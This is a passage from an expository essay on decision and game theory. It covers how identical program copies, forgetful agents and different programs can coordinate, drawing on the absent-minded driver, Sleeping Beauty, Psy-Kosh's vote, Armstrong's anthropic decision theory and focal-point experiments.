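| 10 | 0.05% | $9.995 |

The exchanged numbers replace Omega's 1 and 2. If one copy draws 3 and the other draws 6, they have different inputs and need only a common rule for using them, such as "the copy with the smaller number says heads." AB was such a rule in the original problem.

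Two copies that can only exchange messages always give the same answer. Independent coin flips without messages give them an even chance of differing, and adding messages lets them raise that chance as close to certainty as they like. Shared randomness doesn't help, because two copies that get the same coin flips stay in the same state however many messages they exchange.

### Identical members of a team

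In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied a general version of the question of whether copies that can't exchange messages can do better than flipping fair coins. In the teams they studied, all members receive the same payoff, and interchangeable members follow the same strategy, possibly a randomized one. A strategy is a *local optimum* if the team can't do better by making a small change to it that all the interchangeable members share. They proved that every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no member can increase the team's payoff by changing strategy alone, even by a large amount.

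To see why, suppose one member could help the team by switching to some action, and every interchangeable member shifts a tiny probability towards that action. With two members and a shift of 1%, exactly one of them acts differently about 2% of the time, and both do so only 0.01% of the time. As the shift gets smaller, the double changes become negligible compared with the single ones, which help on average. The team would therefore gain from a small shared change, so its strategy was not a local optimum. Emmons and colleagues note that their argument resembles Taylor's proof about memoryless agents.

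Their leading example closely resembles the differing game. Two self-driving taxis can each serve a group going home or a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best strategy they can share is for each to flip a fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average. As the theorem implies, neither taxi can improve on this alone, because whatever it does, the other has an even chance of choosing the same group.

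The theorem requires a common payoff, so it doesn't cover Hofstadter's version of the telegram game, in which the winner keeps everything. It would apply if the trillionaire paid all twenty players whenever exactly one telegram arrived. If each of the others sends a telegram with probability 1/20, a player who sends one has a 0.95¹⁹ chance of being the only sender. A player who doesn't send one has a 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ chance that exactly one of the others does. Both chances are 37.7%, so no player has a reason to ignore the die.

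Emmons and colleagues also asked what happens if several members change at once and in different ways. They proved that, outside a class of special cases, a shared local optimum remains a local optimum under such changes if and only if it involves no randomness. The taxis' coin flips therefore stop being a local optimum. If one taxi goes to work with probability 1/2 + d and the other with probability 1/2 − d, they serve different groups with probability 1/2 + 2d², so any difference helps. Once one taxi is more likely to go to work, the other does better by going home.

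They regard such instability as a possible source of coordination failures, and it may be common. They generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, searched each for the best shared strategy, and found that 36% to 60% of these strategies were unstable, depending on the game's size. In games where the highest payoffs always came from choosing the same action, the best shared strategy was always stable.

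For copies that need to differ, though, the instability may help. AB and BA are both better than coin flips, and any small difference between the copies favors one of these outcomes. But each copy has to learn which answer the other is more likely to give, and it can't do that without messages or repeated play.

It can also be better not to attempt the ideal division. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. The team scores 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot independently chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time. The division would have to score about 2.6 times as much as all choosing a to be worth attempting. Robots without numbers should therefore all choose a, and Emmons and colleagues show that this solution is stable.

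Numbering the copies also allows a stable solution to the two-run problem. Suppose each copy chooses its whole policy before it learns whether it is 1 or 2, with either number equally likely. The copies are then interchangeable. Emmons and colleagues compare such choices to writing laws behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows what position they will occupy. If both copies choose AB (answer A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2), they share one strategy without randomness but give different answers. If one copy alone switched to AA or BB, it would earn $5 on average instead of $10, and if it switched to BA, it would earn nothing.

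### Two cafés and an opponent

Shared randomness doesn't help copies that need to differ, and copies that only need to match can do without it, but it matters in some other games. In a game with *imperfect recall*, a player forgets something she knew or did earlier, like a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave an example of such a game that has no Nash equilibrium if the player randomizes separately at each decision, but has one if her decisions can share randomness. Two copies that can't communicate are in the same position as this player, since neither knows what the other has chosen.

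Jessica Taylor described a version of the game in which Alice has two copies that can randomize independently but can't communicate. Each copy goes to one of two cafés, and Alice gains 5 if the copies meet. An opponent, Bob, also picks a café. If he picks the one where both copies are, Alice loses 1 and he gains 1.

Let p be the probability that each copy goes to café 1, and b the probability that Bob does. The copies meet at café 1 with probability p² and at café 2 with probability (1 − p)². Alice's expected payoff is therefore

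(5 − b)p² + (4 + b)(1 − p)².

Both squared terms have positive coefficients, so the function is convex in p and reaches its maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. If Bob flips a fair coin, for example, Alice gets 4.5 when p is 0 or 1 but only 2.25 when p is 1/2. When the copies flip independent coins, they often go to different cafés, which lowers Alice's payoff far more than meeting Bob does.

The game has no Nash equilibrium. If Bob is more likely to go to café 1, Alice does best by sending both copies to café 2, but then Bob would do better by always going there too. The same argument works with the cafés swapped. If Bob flips a fair coin, Alice does best by sending both copies to the same café for certain, but then Bob would do better by going to that café. Flipping a fair coin is a best reply for Bob only if p is 1/2, and in that case Alice could double her payoff by choosing one café for both copies.

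Numbering the copies doesn't help. Alice could then choose a different probability for each copy, but her best reply to Bob would still be to send both to the same café for certain, and Bob would still want to follow them.

Now suppose that both copies can see a coin that Bob can't see, and go to café 1 on heads and café 2 on tails. They always meet, and Bob finds them half the time whatever he does, so Alice gets 5 − 0.5, or 4.5. Bob can't improve his chances, and if he flips a fair coin, Alice can't get more than 4.5. This is an equilibrium. (Game theorists have a general notion of *correlated equilibrium* for players who act on linked signals.)

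The shared coin adds only 0.5 to what Alice can guarantee without randomness, which is less than its role in the equilibrium suggests. She can guarantee 4 by always sending both copies to café 1 and putting up with Bob.

### When a fixed plan is worse than separate coins

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar game in which the coin matters more. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She gets 3 if her two choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way, and −1 otherwise. The goalkeeper's payoffs are the reverse.

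If both players flip fair coins at every decision, the shooter's payoff averages 0. This isn't an equilibrium, because she could choose left both times and average 1 against a goalkeeper who flips a coin. But a goalkeeper who knew she always chose left would dive left, and she would get −1.

| How the pair of choices is made | Cafés: what Alice can be sure of | Penalty: what the shooter can be sure of |
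|---|---|---|
| The same fixed choice both times | 4 | −1 |
| A separate fair coin for each choice | 2.25 | 0 |
| One secret coin for both choices | 4.5 | 1 |

The figures are averages against an opponent who knows the method but not how the coins land. Alice's copies risk more by missing each other than by being predictable, so a fixed plan is better for them than separate coins. The shooter risks more by being predictable, so separate coins are better. A shared secret coin is best in both games because it coordinates the choices and hides them from the opponent.

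Tewolde and colleagues connect the missing equilibrium to a *duality gap*, which is how much better a player can do when her opponent must commit to a strategy first than when she must. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium exists only if the gap is zero. The gap is 1 − 0 = 1 for the shooter. For Alice it is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, which confirms that the café game has no equilibrium without a shared coin.

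Some weaker kinds of equilibrium treat each decision as if a separate person made it. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) define four in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* and prove that every finite game has at least one of each. In the café game, if each copy considers changing only its own destination, nobody has a reason to change when both copies and Bob are at café 1. A copy that left would give up 4 and get nothing. All three flipping fair coins is also stable in this sense and gives Alice a payoff of 2.25. The game lacks an equilibrium only if Alice can move both copies at once, as she does when she chooses a policy.

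According to the forum contributor who discussed the game with her, Taylor took this as a reason to judge each choice separately, as a causal theorist would, instead of using updateless decision theory. He replied that Alice's copies would win less that way, but he conceded that it was debatable which assumptions were more realistic. He is right about the payoffs, since 4 and 2.25 are both below 4.5. But an agent can get 4.5 only if it has a shared secret coin, which UDT1.1 does not provide.

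### Where a shared secret can come from

The same contributor suggested that an agent might obtain one by generating a long list of random numbers and storing it in memory as soon as it expects to play games like Wichardt's. Any copies made later will inherit the list. When they reach the cafés, both look up the same entry and go where it indicates, without communicating. He called such an agent UDT1.2, though he was not sure the change deserved a version number, because nobody had specified very clearly how an updateless agent should behave towards other players.

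Whether storing such a list is legitimate depends on why the players lack a shared coin. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) objects that the forgetful footballer would need some memory of her earlier choice to carry out the plan "left twice or right twice, with equal probability". Tewolde and colleagues exclude such plans from their analysis for the same reason. Excluding them is fair if the game is meant to model forgetting, but Alice's copies need to remember only a list she made before the game began, not what they chose.

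The list must also be secret. A reader said that he used to practise generating pseudorandom digits in his head from the day's date, and that his methods would be good enough here. They would be, as long as Bob didn't know them, since Bob can look up the date too.

Two agents created separately don't inherit a common list, so the contributor added a second, cryptographic method. He assumed that the agents can't extract secrets from each other's source code, but that each can simulate a conversation with the other and learn whatever it is willing to reveal. Each agent keeps one key private and makes another public. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same number, which they use to generate their shared random choices. Bob can learn both public keys by simulating conversations with the agents, but he can't reconstruct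 the number from those keys.

The table compares these resources in the differing game and the café game.

| What the copies have | Differing game, $10 each for a difference | Café game, what Alice can be sure of on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shared program | $0 | 4 |
| Separate coins, which both copies flip | $5 | 2.25 |
| A shared secret coin | $0 | 4.5 |
| Different numbers | $10 | 4 |
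| Separate coins and private messages | Almost $10 | 4.5 |

Inheriting a list makes the copies more alike, so it can't help them differ. In the two-run problem they need something that distinguishes them, which must come either from outside, like Omega's numbers, or from coins that land differently. The numbers don't have to be secret, because nobody is trying to stop the copies from collecting their money. In the café game, by contrast, the copies need something they share and Bob doesn't know.

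Separate coins and private messages can give the copies both numbers and a shared secret coin. Each copy flips a coin and tells the other the result. If the coins differ, the copies can use the results as their numbers, with the copy that got heads saying A and the copy that got tails saying B. They can also agree to treat matching coins as heads and differing coins as tails, which gives them a shared fair coin. If Bob overhears the messages, the shared coin is no longer secret, but the copies can still tell which of them is which.

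## Copies that do not know where they are: the absent-minded driver and Psy-Kosh's vote

A copy without a number doesn't know which of the two copies it is. This ignorance may seem to be what limits it to flipping a coin, which would put the two-run problem among the puzzles about self-locating belief. In the best-known one, Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads she wakes on Monday only. On tails she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first waking. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. *Thirders* say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

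Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state both rules in a general form. Suppose the agent now observes I. For a decision point h at which the agent observes I, and a complete history z in which it does so,

thirding: probability of being at h = P(h) / (expected number of times the agent observes I)

halving: probability that z is the actual history = P(z) / P(the agent observes I at least once)

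The halfer and thirder rules can disagree only if the agent might make the same observation more than once in a single history. In the two-run problem, each input occurs exactly once in every history, so the two rules give the same probabilities. They also agree about a copy that has not yet read its number. Every history contains two copies, so this copy is equally likely to be either one and has learned nothing about the history. Copies that have read their numbers can still fail to collect the money, so the difficulty doesn't come from these probabilities.

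### What the number is worth

Copies without numbers earn at most $5 each on average, and numbered copies can earn $10, so the number is worth $5 a copy, but only to an agent whose output depends on it. An agent that scores acts and breaks ties alphabetically gets nothing with or without a number. An agent whose copies flip separate coins gets $5 a copy on average either way. A causal theorist who thinks the other copy is equally likely to say A or B values each letter at $5 both before and after reading her number, so she wouldn't pay a dollar to read it.

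The number lets the copies earn the money because it gives them different inputs, which don't need to reveal where each copy is. Suppose Omega shuffles a red card and a green card and gives one to each copy. Neither learns whether it is copy 1 or copy 2, but the policy "A on red, B on green" still earns them $10 each.

### The absent-minded driver

Location matters in a problem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver can leave a motorway at either of two junctions. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he never exits. The junctions look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first.

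His decision procedure may run twice. It should output "continue" and then "exit", but it receives the same input both times. One probability p of continuing has to serve both junctions, so his average payoff is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of the average payoff is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the driver should continue with probability 2/3 at each junction. This yields an average of 4/3, compared with 0 for always exiting and 1 for always continuing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) traces this need for randomness to the p² term in the payoff, which appears because the driver may use the same probability twice. Dai points out that a deterministic rule would do as well if the driver's input varied in its details, since any rule that has the driver exit on a third of the possible inputs is optimal.

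If signs show which junction is first, the driver continues there, exits at the second and gets 4. Colours help less if he does not know their order. Suppose one junction is red and the other green, and either is equally likely to come first. His best plan is to continue at one colour and exit at the other, which yields 4 half the time and 0 half the time.

| What distinguishes the runs | Two-run problem, each run | Driver |
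|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but each run can randomise | $5 | 1.33 |
| Colours in an unknown order | $10 | 2 |
| Numbers or signs | $10 | 4 |

In the two-run problem, colours work as well as numbers for telling the runs apart, because AB and BA are equally good outcomes. The absent-minded driver needs one particular order, continue and then exit, so a sign telling him which intersection he has reached is more useful to him than a colour that only distinguishes the two. His procedure also runs a second time only if the first run returns "continue". The number of runs therefore depends on what he does, so halfers and thirders can disagree about his situation.

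### Recalculating at a junction

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. Before setting out, he plans to continue at both junctions, because that gives him 1 and planning to exit gives him 0. When he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, while continuing is worth 1. So he wants to exit, but if he reasons this way he will exit at the first junction and get 0. Battigalli (1997) describes it as one of Piccione and Rubinstein's main points that a plan that was best at the outset need not be consistent over time, even though the decision maker's preferences over outcomes never change.

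Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If the driver follows the best plan, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3. By thirding, the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders, and picks a new probability r of continuing, to use here and at any junction still ahead. He values it at

(3/5)(4r − 3r²) + (2/5)(4 − 3r),

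which is highest at r = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second junction less often, so 3/5 is no longer the right belief, and a further revision follows. The belief and the choice fit together only at 4/9, which averages about 1.19 instead of 1.33.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that the driver was claiming too much control. At a junction, he decides only what he does there, and he must take his behaviour at the other junction as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one, then

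value of exiting = (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5

value of continuing = (3/5) × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5

Exiting and continuing are worth the same to him under this plan, so he has no reason to abandon it. If he expects to continue with probability q, exiting is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q), and these are equal only when q is 2/3. If q is lower, he would rather continue for certain, and if it is higher, he would rather exit.

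Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver reasons causally and is a thirder. An evidential halfer reaches the same plan by different reasoning. He reaches the first junction in every history, so finding himself at a junction tells him nothing about which history is real. He also assumes that he will continue with the same probability p at both junctions. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p², just as he did before setting out.

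### Psy-Kosh's vote

The LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh devised a problem with a similar conflict but without copies, amnesia or predictors. An organiser tosses a fair coin and chooses deciders at random from ten people, one if the coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails. Each decider learns that she is a decider, but not how many others there are, and says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders all say yea, a charity receives $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it receives $700 either way. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

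Suppose the ten people agree on a plan before the toss. "Yea" is worth (1,000 + 100)/2, or $550, and "nay" is worth $700, so they plan to say nay. Then one of them learns that she is a decider. She was nine times as likely to be a decider on tails as on heads, so she is 90% confident of tails. She values yea at 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100, or $910, and nay at $700. Now yea looks better, although everyone knew in advance that each decider would receive this information.

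Her 90% is a correct, ordinary Bayesian update. The mistake is that on tails, nine deciders jointly produce $1,000 and each counts the full amount. If each counts only an equal share, yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100, or $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700, or $140. These are the original $550 and $700 divided by five, the average number of deciders.

The figures are the same if the organiser picks one decider at random and follows only her answer. A decider's answer then counts with probability 1/9 on tails and for certain on heads. She should therefore give tails and heads equal weight in the cases where her answer counts, so she says nay without dividing any credit.

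Under Psy-Kosh's own rule, a causal theorist also needs to predict the other deciders.

| What she expects the others to say | Value of yea | Value of nay |
|---|---|---|
| Nay | $10 | $700 |
| Yea | $910 | $70 |

A decider will say whichever of yea or nay she expects the other deciders to say. Both answers are therefore stable, just as AB and BA are both stable when AB is worth more, and updating on being a decider doesn't select the better one.

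### Counting each copy once

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a simpler example of double counting. Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, and chooses Left or Right each time. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 per waking on tails. Before the toss, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. But on waking, an evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or about 2.67. She counts the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in assuming she will choose Right both times.

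A causal halfer makes the opposite mistake of not counting the second waking. The mistake does no harm in this example, but it would if Left had a payoff of 3, because Right would then be the better plan.

| Reasoner | Left pays 5: values of Left and Right | Left pays 3: values of Left and Right |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before the toss | 2.50, 2.00 | 1.50, 2.00 |
| Causal thirder | 1.67, 1.33 | 1.00, 1.33 |
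| Evidential halfer | 2.50, 2.00 | 1.50, 2.00 |
| Evidential thirder | 1.67, 2.67 (wrong choice) | 1.00, 2.67 |
| Causal halfer | 2.50, 1.00 | 1.50, 1.00 (wrong choice) |

Causal thirders and evidential halfers each count the second waking once. Psy-Kosh's decider who says yea reasons like an evidential thirder, but she can't easily avoid the problem by becoming a halfer, because the deciders are ten separate people and each has learned something about the coin in the ordinary way. A halfer who treated the ten people as one agent would stay at 50%, because there was going to be a decider anyway.

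### Armstrong's linked decisions

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to settle such cases without self-locating probabilities. He has Beauty consider, at each waking, a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 on tails. Before going to sleep, she can work out what she would want her later selves to do. If she cares about their total winnings, buying is worth

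(1/2) × 2(1 − x) − (1/2) × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should buy below £2/3, like thirders. If she cares about the average over her wakings, buying is worth 1/2 − x, so they should buy below £1/2, like halfers. Her opinion of the coin is the same in both cases, and only her concern for her other selves differs. That concern makes no difference in the two-run problem, where both copies always receive the same amount.

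Some copies never had an earlier self. Armstrong argues that they should still act as if one had made a plan, because how a decision problem came about is irrelevant. This argument covers identical copies, but for agents who differ, he introduces the *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if two agents who believe it will make decisions that satisfy it. An agent following anthropic decision theory implements a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. The agent then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each possible world.

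In the prisoner's dilemma, twins who believe they will decide alike both cooperate, so the belief is self-confirming. If they instead believe they will decide differently, they both defect, which makes the belief false because they have decided alike.

The two-run problem reverses this if the copies break ties alphabetically, because both then say A whether they believe they will match or differ. The belief that they will match is self-confirming, though they earn nothing by matching, and the belief that they will differ is false. With either the odd-and-even rule or a bonus for AB, the belief that they will differ comes true instead.

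Slepnev complained that Armstrong had dropped the idea of choosing a whole policy and gone back to UDT1, and he made the same complaint about functional decision theory. This is a fair reading of Armstrong's definition. The agent maximises over its own decisions once it has accepted a linking, and the definition doesn't say which linking to accept when several are self-confirming. An agent that accepts "we will match" gets the same result as UDT1.

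But a linking can be any restriction on joint decisions, including one that permits only AB. If both copies accept that linking, copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B and the linking is true. An agent that compared all the self-confirming linkings and accepted one with the highest payoff would in effect be choosing a policy. Armstrong's argument for linkings favours this reading, because he asks what a common ancestor of the agents would want them all to accept, and an ancestor of the two copies would want AB or BA. His treatment of Sleeping Beauty can't show which reading is right, because she receives the same input at every waking, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The charge is therefore correct about the procedure as he wrote it, though his own reasons support Dai's repair.

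### Do different numbers break the link?

Armstrong allows for linked decisions between agents who differ. In one of his examples, each agent has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. The agents can still count on making the same decision if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above that, but not if it is in between. For numbered copies, one might ask whether A's output on input 1 is evidence about its output on input 2.

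Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) shows that such a link can cost an agent money. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday. One coin makes her Monday room white or black. A second coin makes her Tuesday room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

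An evidential theorist does take them all. In a white room, she gives probability 2/3 to "opposite". The black room presents her with exactly the same choice, so she treats accepting here as strong evidence that she accepts there too. She values accepting at

(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4.

A causal theorist counts only the present bet, values it at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24, or −2, and refuses it. Refusing was also the better plan before the experiment, when always accepting this bet was worth (1/2) × 18 − (1/2) × 24, or −3.

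Conitzer explains that seeing white rules out the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money, where Monday is black and Tuesday is grey. The evidential theorist therefore counts the gains from accepting in black rooms but not the loss. An agent who kept the same link but used her prior beliefs would get −3 and refuse, so the link does harm only in combination with the update.

In the two-run problem, reading a number doesn't rule out any history, so it can't bias the calculation in this way. But the link between the copies doesn't help, because matching answers earn nothing.

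In other problems, an agent needs a link between different inputs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. A causal theorist who gives no weight to being someone whose shoes are a different colour from those she sees may be unable to justify the plan she would have chosen beforehand. The paper therefore lets an agent give weight to being someone in an equivalent situation, even if the corresponding acts have different labels there. For the two runs, such a relabelling could match choosing A here with choosing B there, and either letter would then earn $10. But A here could also match A there, and Cooper and colleagues take the relationship as part of the problem's description, so the runs can't use the theory to work out which one holds.

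### Which beliefs fit the best plan

Several theorems relate the best prior plan to the policies that are *stable* under these ways of reasoning. A policy is stable if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it wherever she finds herself. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan is always stable for a causal thirder, provided that only exact copies of her depend on her choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 manuscript *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* shows that every best plan is stable for an evidential halfer, and that every policy stable for an evidential halfer is stable for a causal thirder, but that neither converse holds. Tewolde and colleagues restate these results and prove them again.

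One of their examples shows both gaps. In the first room, a player chooses left, centre or right. If she chooses left, she faces the same choice again and can't tell that it is the second time. If she chooses right, either the first or the second time, she goes to another room and chooses X or Y. She gets 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, and 1 for choosing right the first time and then Y. She gets nothing for any other sequence.

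| Policy | Average payoff | Stable for a causal thirder | Stable for an evidential halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A causal thirder who expects to choose centre sees no benefit in deviating only once, because the payoff of 5 requires both a left and a right. An evidential halfer considers changing her behaviour on both visits to the first room, so she finds the policy worth 1.25. But if she expects to choose right and Y, she also sees no reason to change, because she would do better only by changing what she does in both rooms, and she considers one room at a time.

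For a causal thirder, stability comes down to a condition on slopes. If U is the expected utility of a policy π, then π is stable exactly when, for every act a,

∂U/∂π(a) ≤ 0,

where the derivative measures what happens when the agent shifts a little probability towards a. For the reason that Emmons and colleagues gave about teams, a small shift has almost the same effect as the single changes that a causal theorist considers.

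Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and other beings that resemble the agent without being exact copies. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist might give probability 1/2 to being a simulation that the predictor runs. Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she isn't, so taking one box is better by $499,500 in expectation.

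In the general case, Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor or relative by a function that turns the agent's policy into its own behaviour. The agent gives more weight to the possibility that she is one whose behaviour responds more strongly to changes in her policy. They call these beliefs generalised generalised thirding, and prove that under them the best plan is stable for a causal theorist whenever all the functions are differentiable. The result also covers agents with several possible observations.

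It fails when a function can jump. There is a problem whose only best plan is unstable under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two reasonable conditions. First, the agent must give some weight to being any exact copy that has a chance of existing, and think that her act makes that copy's matching act more likely. Second, she must give no weight to situations that have no chance of occurring.

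### From a stable plan to the money

Tewolde and colleagues prove that causal thirders and evidential halfers have the same stable policies whenever no history repeats an observation. These policies are the Nash equilibria of a team game with one player for each input. So in the two-run problem, the stable policies are AB, BA, and having each run flip its own fair coin.

| Problem | Stable policies for a causal thirder | Average payoff |
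|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | Continue with probability 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Psy-Kosh's vote | Nay | $700 |
| | Yea | $550 |
| | Yea with probability of about 71% | About $160 |
| Two-run problem | AB or BA | $10 each |
| | Separate fair coins | $5 each |

The absent-minded driver problem has only one stable policy, so a causal thirder who settles on a stable policy has found the best plan. In Psy-Kosh's vote and the two-run problem, she may settle on a worse stable policy. The theorems guarantee that the best plan is stable, but they give her no reason to expect that policy rather than another stable one.

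Excluding the coins would still not coordinate the two runs. The theorems test a policy the agent already expects to follow, and they assume that all her runs follow the same one. They don't ensure that run 1 and run 2 will both expect AB or both expect BA.

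## When the two players are different programs

Dai's repair works because two runs of one deterministic program select the same policy. He called it straightforward "in the case where every agent already has the same source code and preferences", as the two runs do. Now suppose the players have the same preferences but different source code.

Two programmers each write a UDT1.1 program to maximise the combined winnings. Omega gives input 1 to the first program and input 2 to the second. Both programs find that AB and BA tie for best. If the first breaks the tie by alphabetical order and the second by reverse alphabetical order, the first selects AB and the second selects BA. Both then output A and earn nothing, although each has followed Dai's definition.

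A program that controls only one output should value AB at 20r and BA at 20(1 − r), where r is the probability that the other program follows AB. It therefore needs an estimate of r, which identical runs could do without. This problem arises only because AB and BA are tied. If AB were worth more than BA, any two programs that selected the best policy would both select AB, however different the rest of their code.

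### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often solve such problems by using an incidental feature of the situation that each can expect the other to notice. He called the resulting equilibrium a *focal point*. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) repeats his example of two army commanders who want to stop advancing without a battle but cannot talk. A river or a ridge may strike both as the obvious place to halt, even if it leaves one side with more land. In Schelling's words, "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) cites one of his informal tests, in which 36 of 42 people who had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails chose heads.

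"1 takes A, 2 takes B" is a focal point of this sort. Numbers and letters both have a familiar order, and the obvious way to combine them is to pair first with first, as Mitchell Porter did without prompting. Merely putting the players in an order can also influence their choices. In a 1993 experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and his co-authors, two players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, but each preferred a different one. The row player's preferred outcome occurred in 19% of cases when both players moved at the same time, and in 62% when the row player moved first, even though the other player could not see the move.

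Now suppose Omega calls the players red and blue, and the options circle and square. Alphabetical order pairs blue with circle. But a programmer might list colours as they appear in a rainbow, from red to blue, and shapes by their number of sides, which pairs red with circle. Neither method is more obvious, so two programmers could easily choose differently. Two runs of the same program would win with these labels as surely as with 1 and 2, because both would use the same rule, even if it were arbitrary.

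For different programs, the payoff depends on how widely programmers share a rule. If each program independently follows AB with probability r and BA otherwise, they succeed as often as copies win Bunthut's matching game, with probability

r² + (1 − r)².

This is 68% when r is 80% and about 89% when r is 94%.

### When partners have to choose differently

In most experiments on focal points, partners try to match. *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) compared matching with differing. Eighty students played in pairs without communicating. Both partners saw the same row of four or eight boxes, each containing a word, symbol or picture. One box stood out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". In some games the partners had to choose the same box and in others different boxes, with £5 each at stake.

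When they had to match, the students chose the odd box 79% of the time with four boxes and 76% with eight. When they had to differ, they chose it 23% and 15% of the time, close to the 25% and 12.5% that random choice would produce. Their choices among the other boxes showed no clear pattern either. Two people choosing at random differ three times in four with four boxes, but only half the time with two.

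The odd box couldn't help them differ because it stood out equally for both partners. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, gave partners a cue that linked each of them to a different option. In their experiment, 200 students played in pairs on a nine-by-nine grid. The partners had bases at opposite edges of the grid and saw two discs, each worth money. Without seeing the partner's claims, a player could claim either disc, both or neither. If both players claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. Otherwise, each earned the value of what they had claimed. The students played 26 such games without learning any results, and each pair earned money from one game chosen at random.

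One disc lay closer to each player in some games but not in others. The table shows what percentage of the players who claimed exactly one disc took the nearer one. The last column gives the chance that two randomly paired players would end up with one disc each, calculated from the frequencies of all claims.

| The two discs | Took the nearer disc | Chance of one disc each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value, one nearer to each player | 94% | 78% |
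| Equal value, neither nearer | Not applicable | 44% |
| Either disc worth more to one player than to the other | 93% and 88% | 72% |
| One disc worth more than the other to both players, one nearer to each | 57% and 70% | 50% |

The equal-value games closely resemble the two-run problem, since partners share a goal and have to choose differently. With the cue, most players follow the rule "take the nearer disc", which sends them to different discs, just as AB gives different outputs for different inputs. Without the cue, they do slightly worse than if each had picked a disc by coin flip, partly because some claim both.

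The other rows show how much a shared goal matters. In the third row of the table, one player earns more than the other whichever disc each takes, but neither has a reason to prefer one disc. The cue (again, one disc is nearer to each player) works almost as well as with equal pay. In the last row, both players want the more valuable disc, and they succeed about as often as if they had flipped coins. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reported an earlier experiment with such grids. Its results were more encouraging for cues that connect players to objects, but those cues also worked less well when the players' interests conflicted.

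### Can the programs predict each other?

Two programs that lack a common rule might try to predict each other. In the 2010 discussion of Dai's post, Nesov proposed mutual prediction as the general basis for coordination. Player 1 knows about player 2, who knows about player 1, so player 1's model of player 2 includes player 1's own decision. He argued that it then shouldn't matter whether the two players are alike. Identical players are the special case in which player 1 finds its own decision at the first step, and using the more general approach loses little.

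Dai replied that he saw two suggested sources of logical correlation, mutual prediction and shared source code, but did not see how mutual prediction could work at all. He asked Nesov to show how it would solve the two-run problem, or any other problem where it had an advantage.

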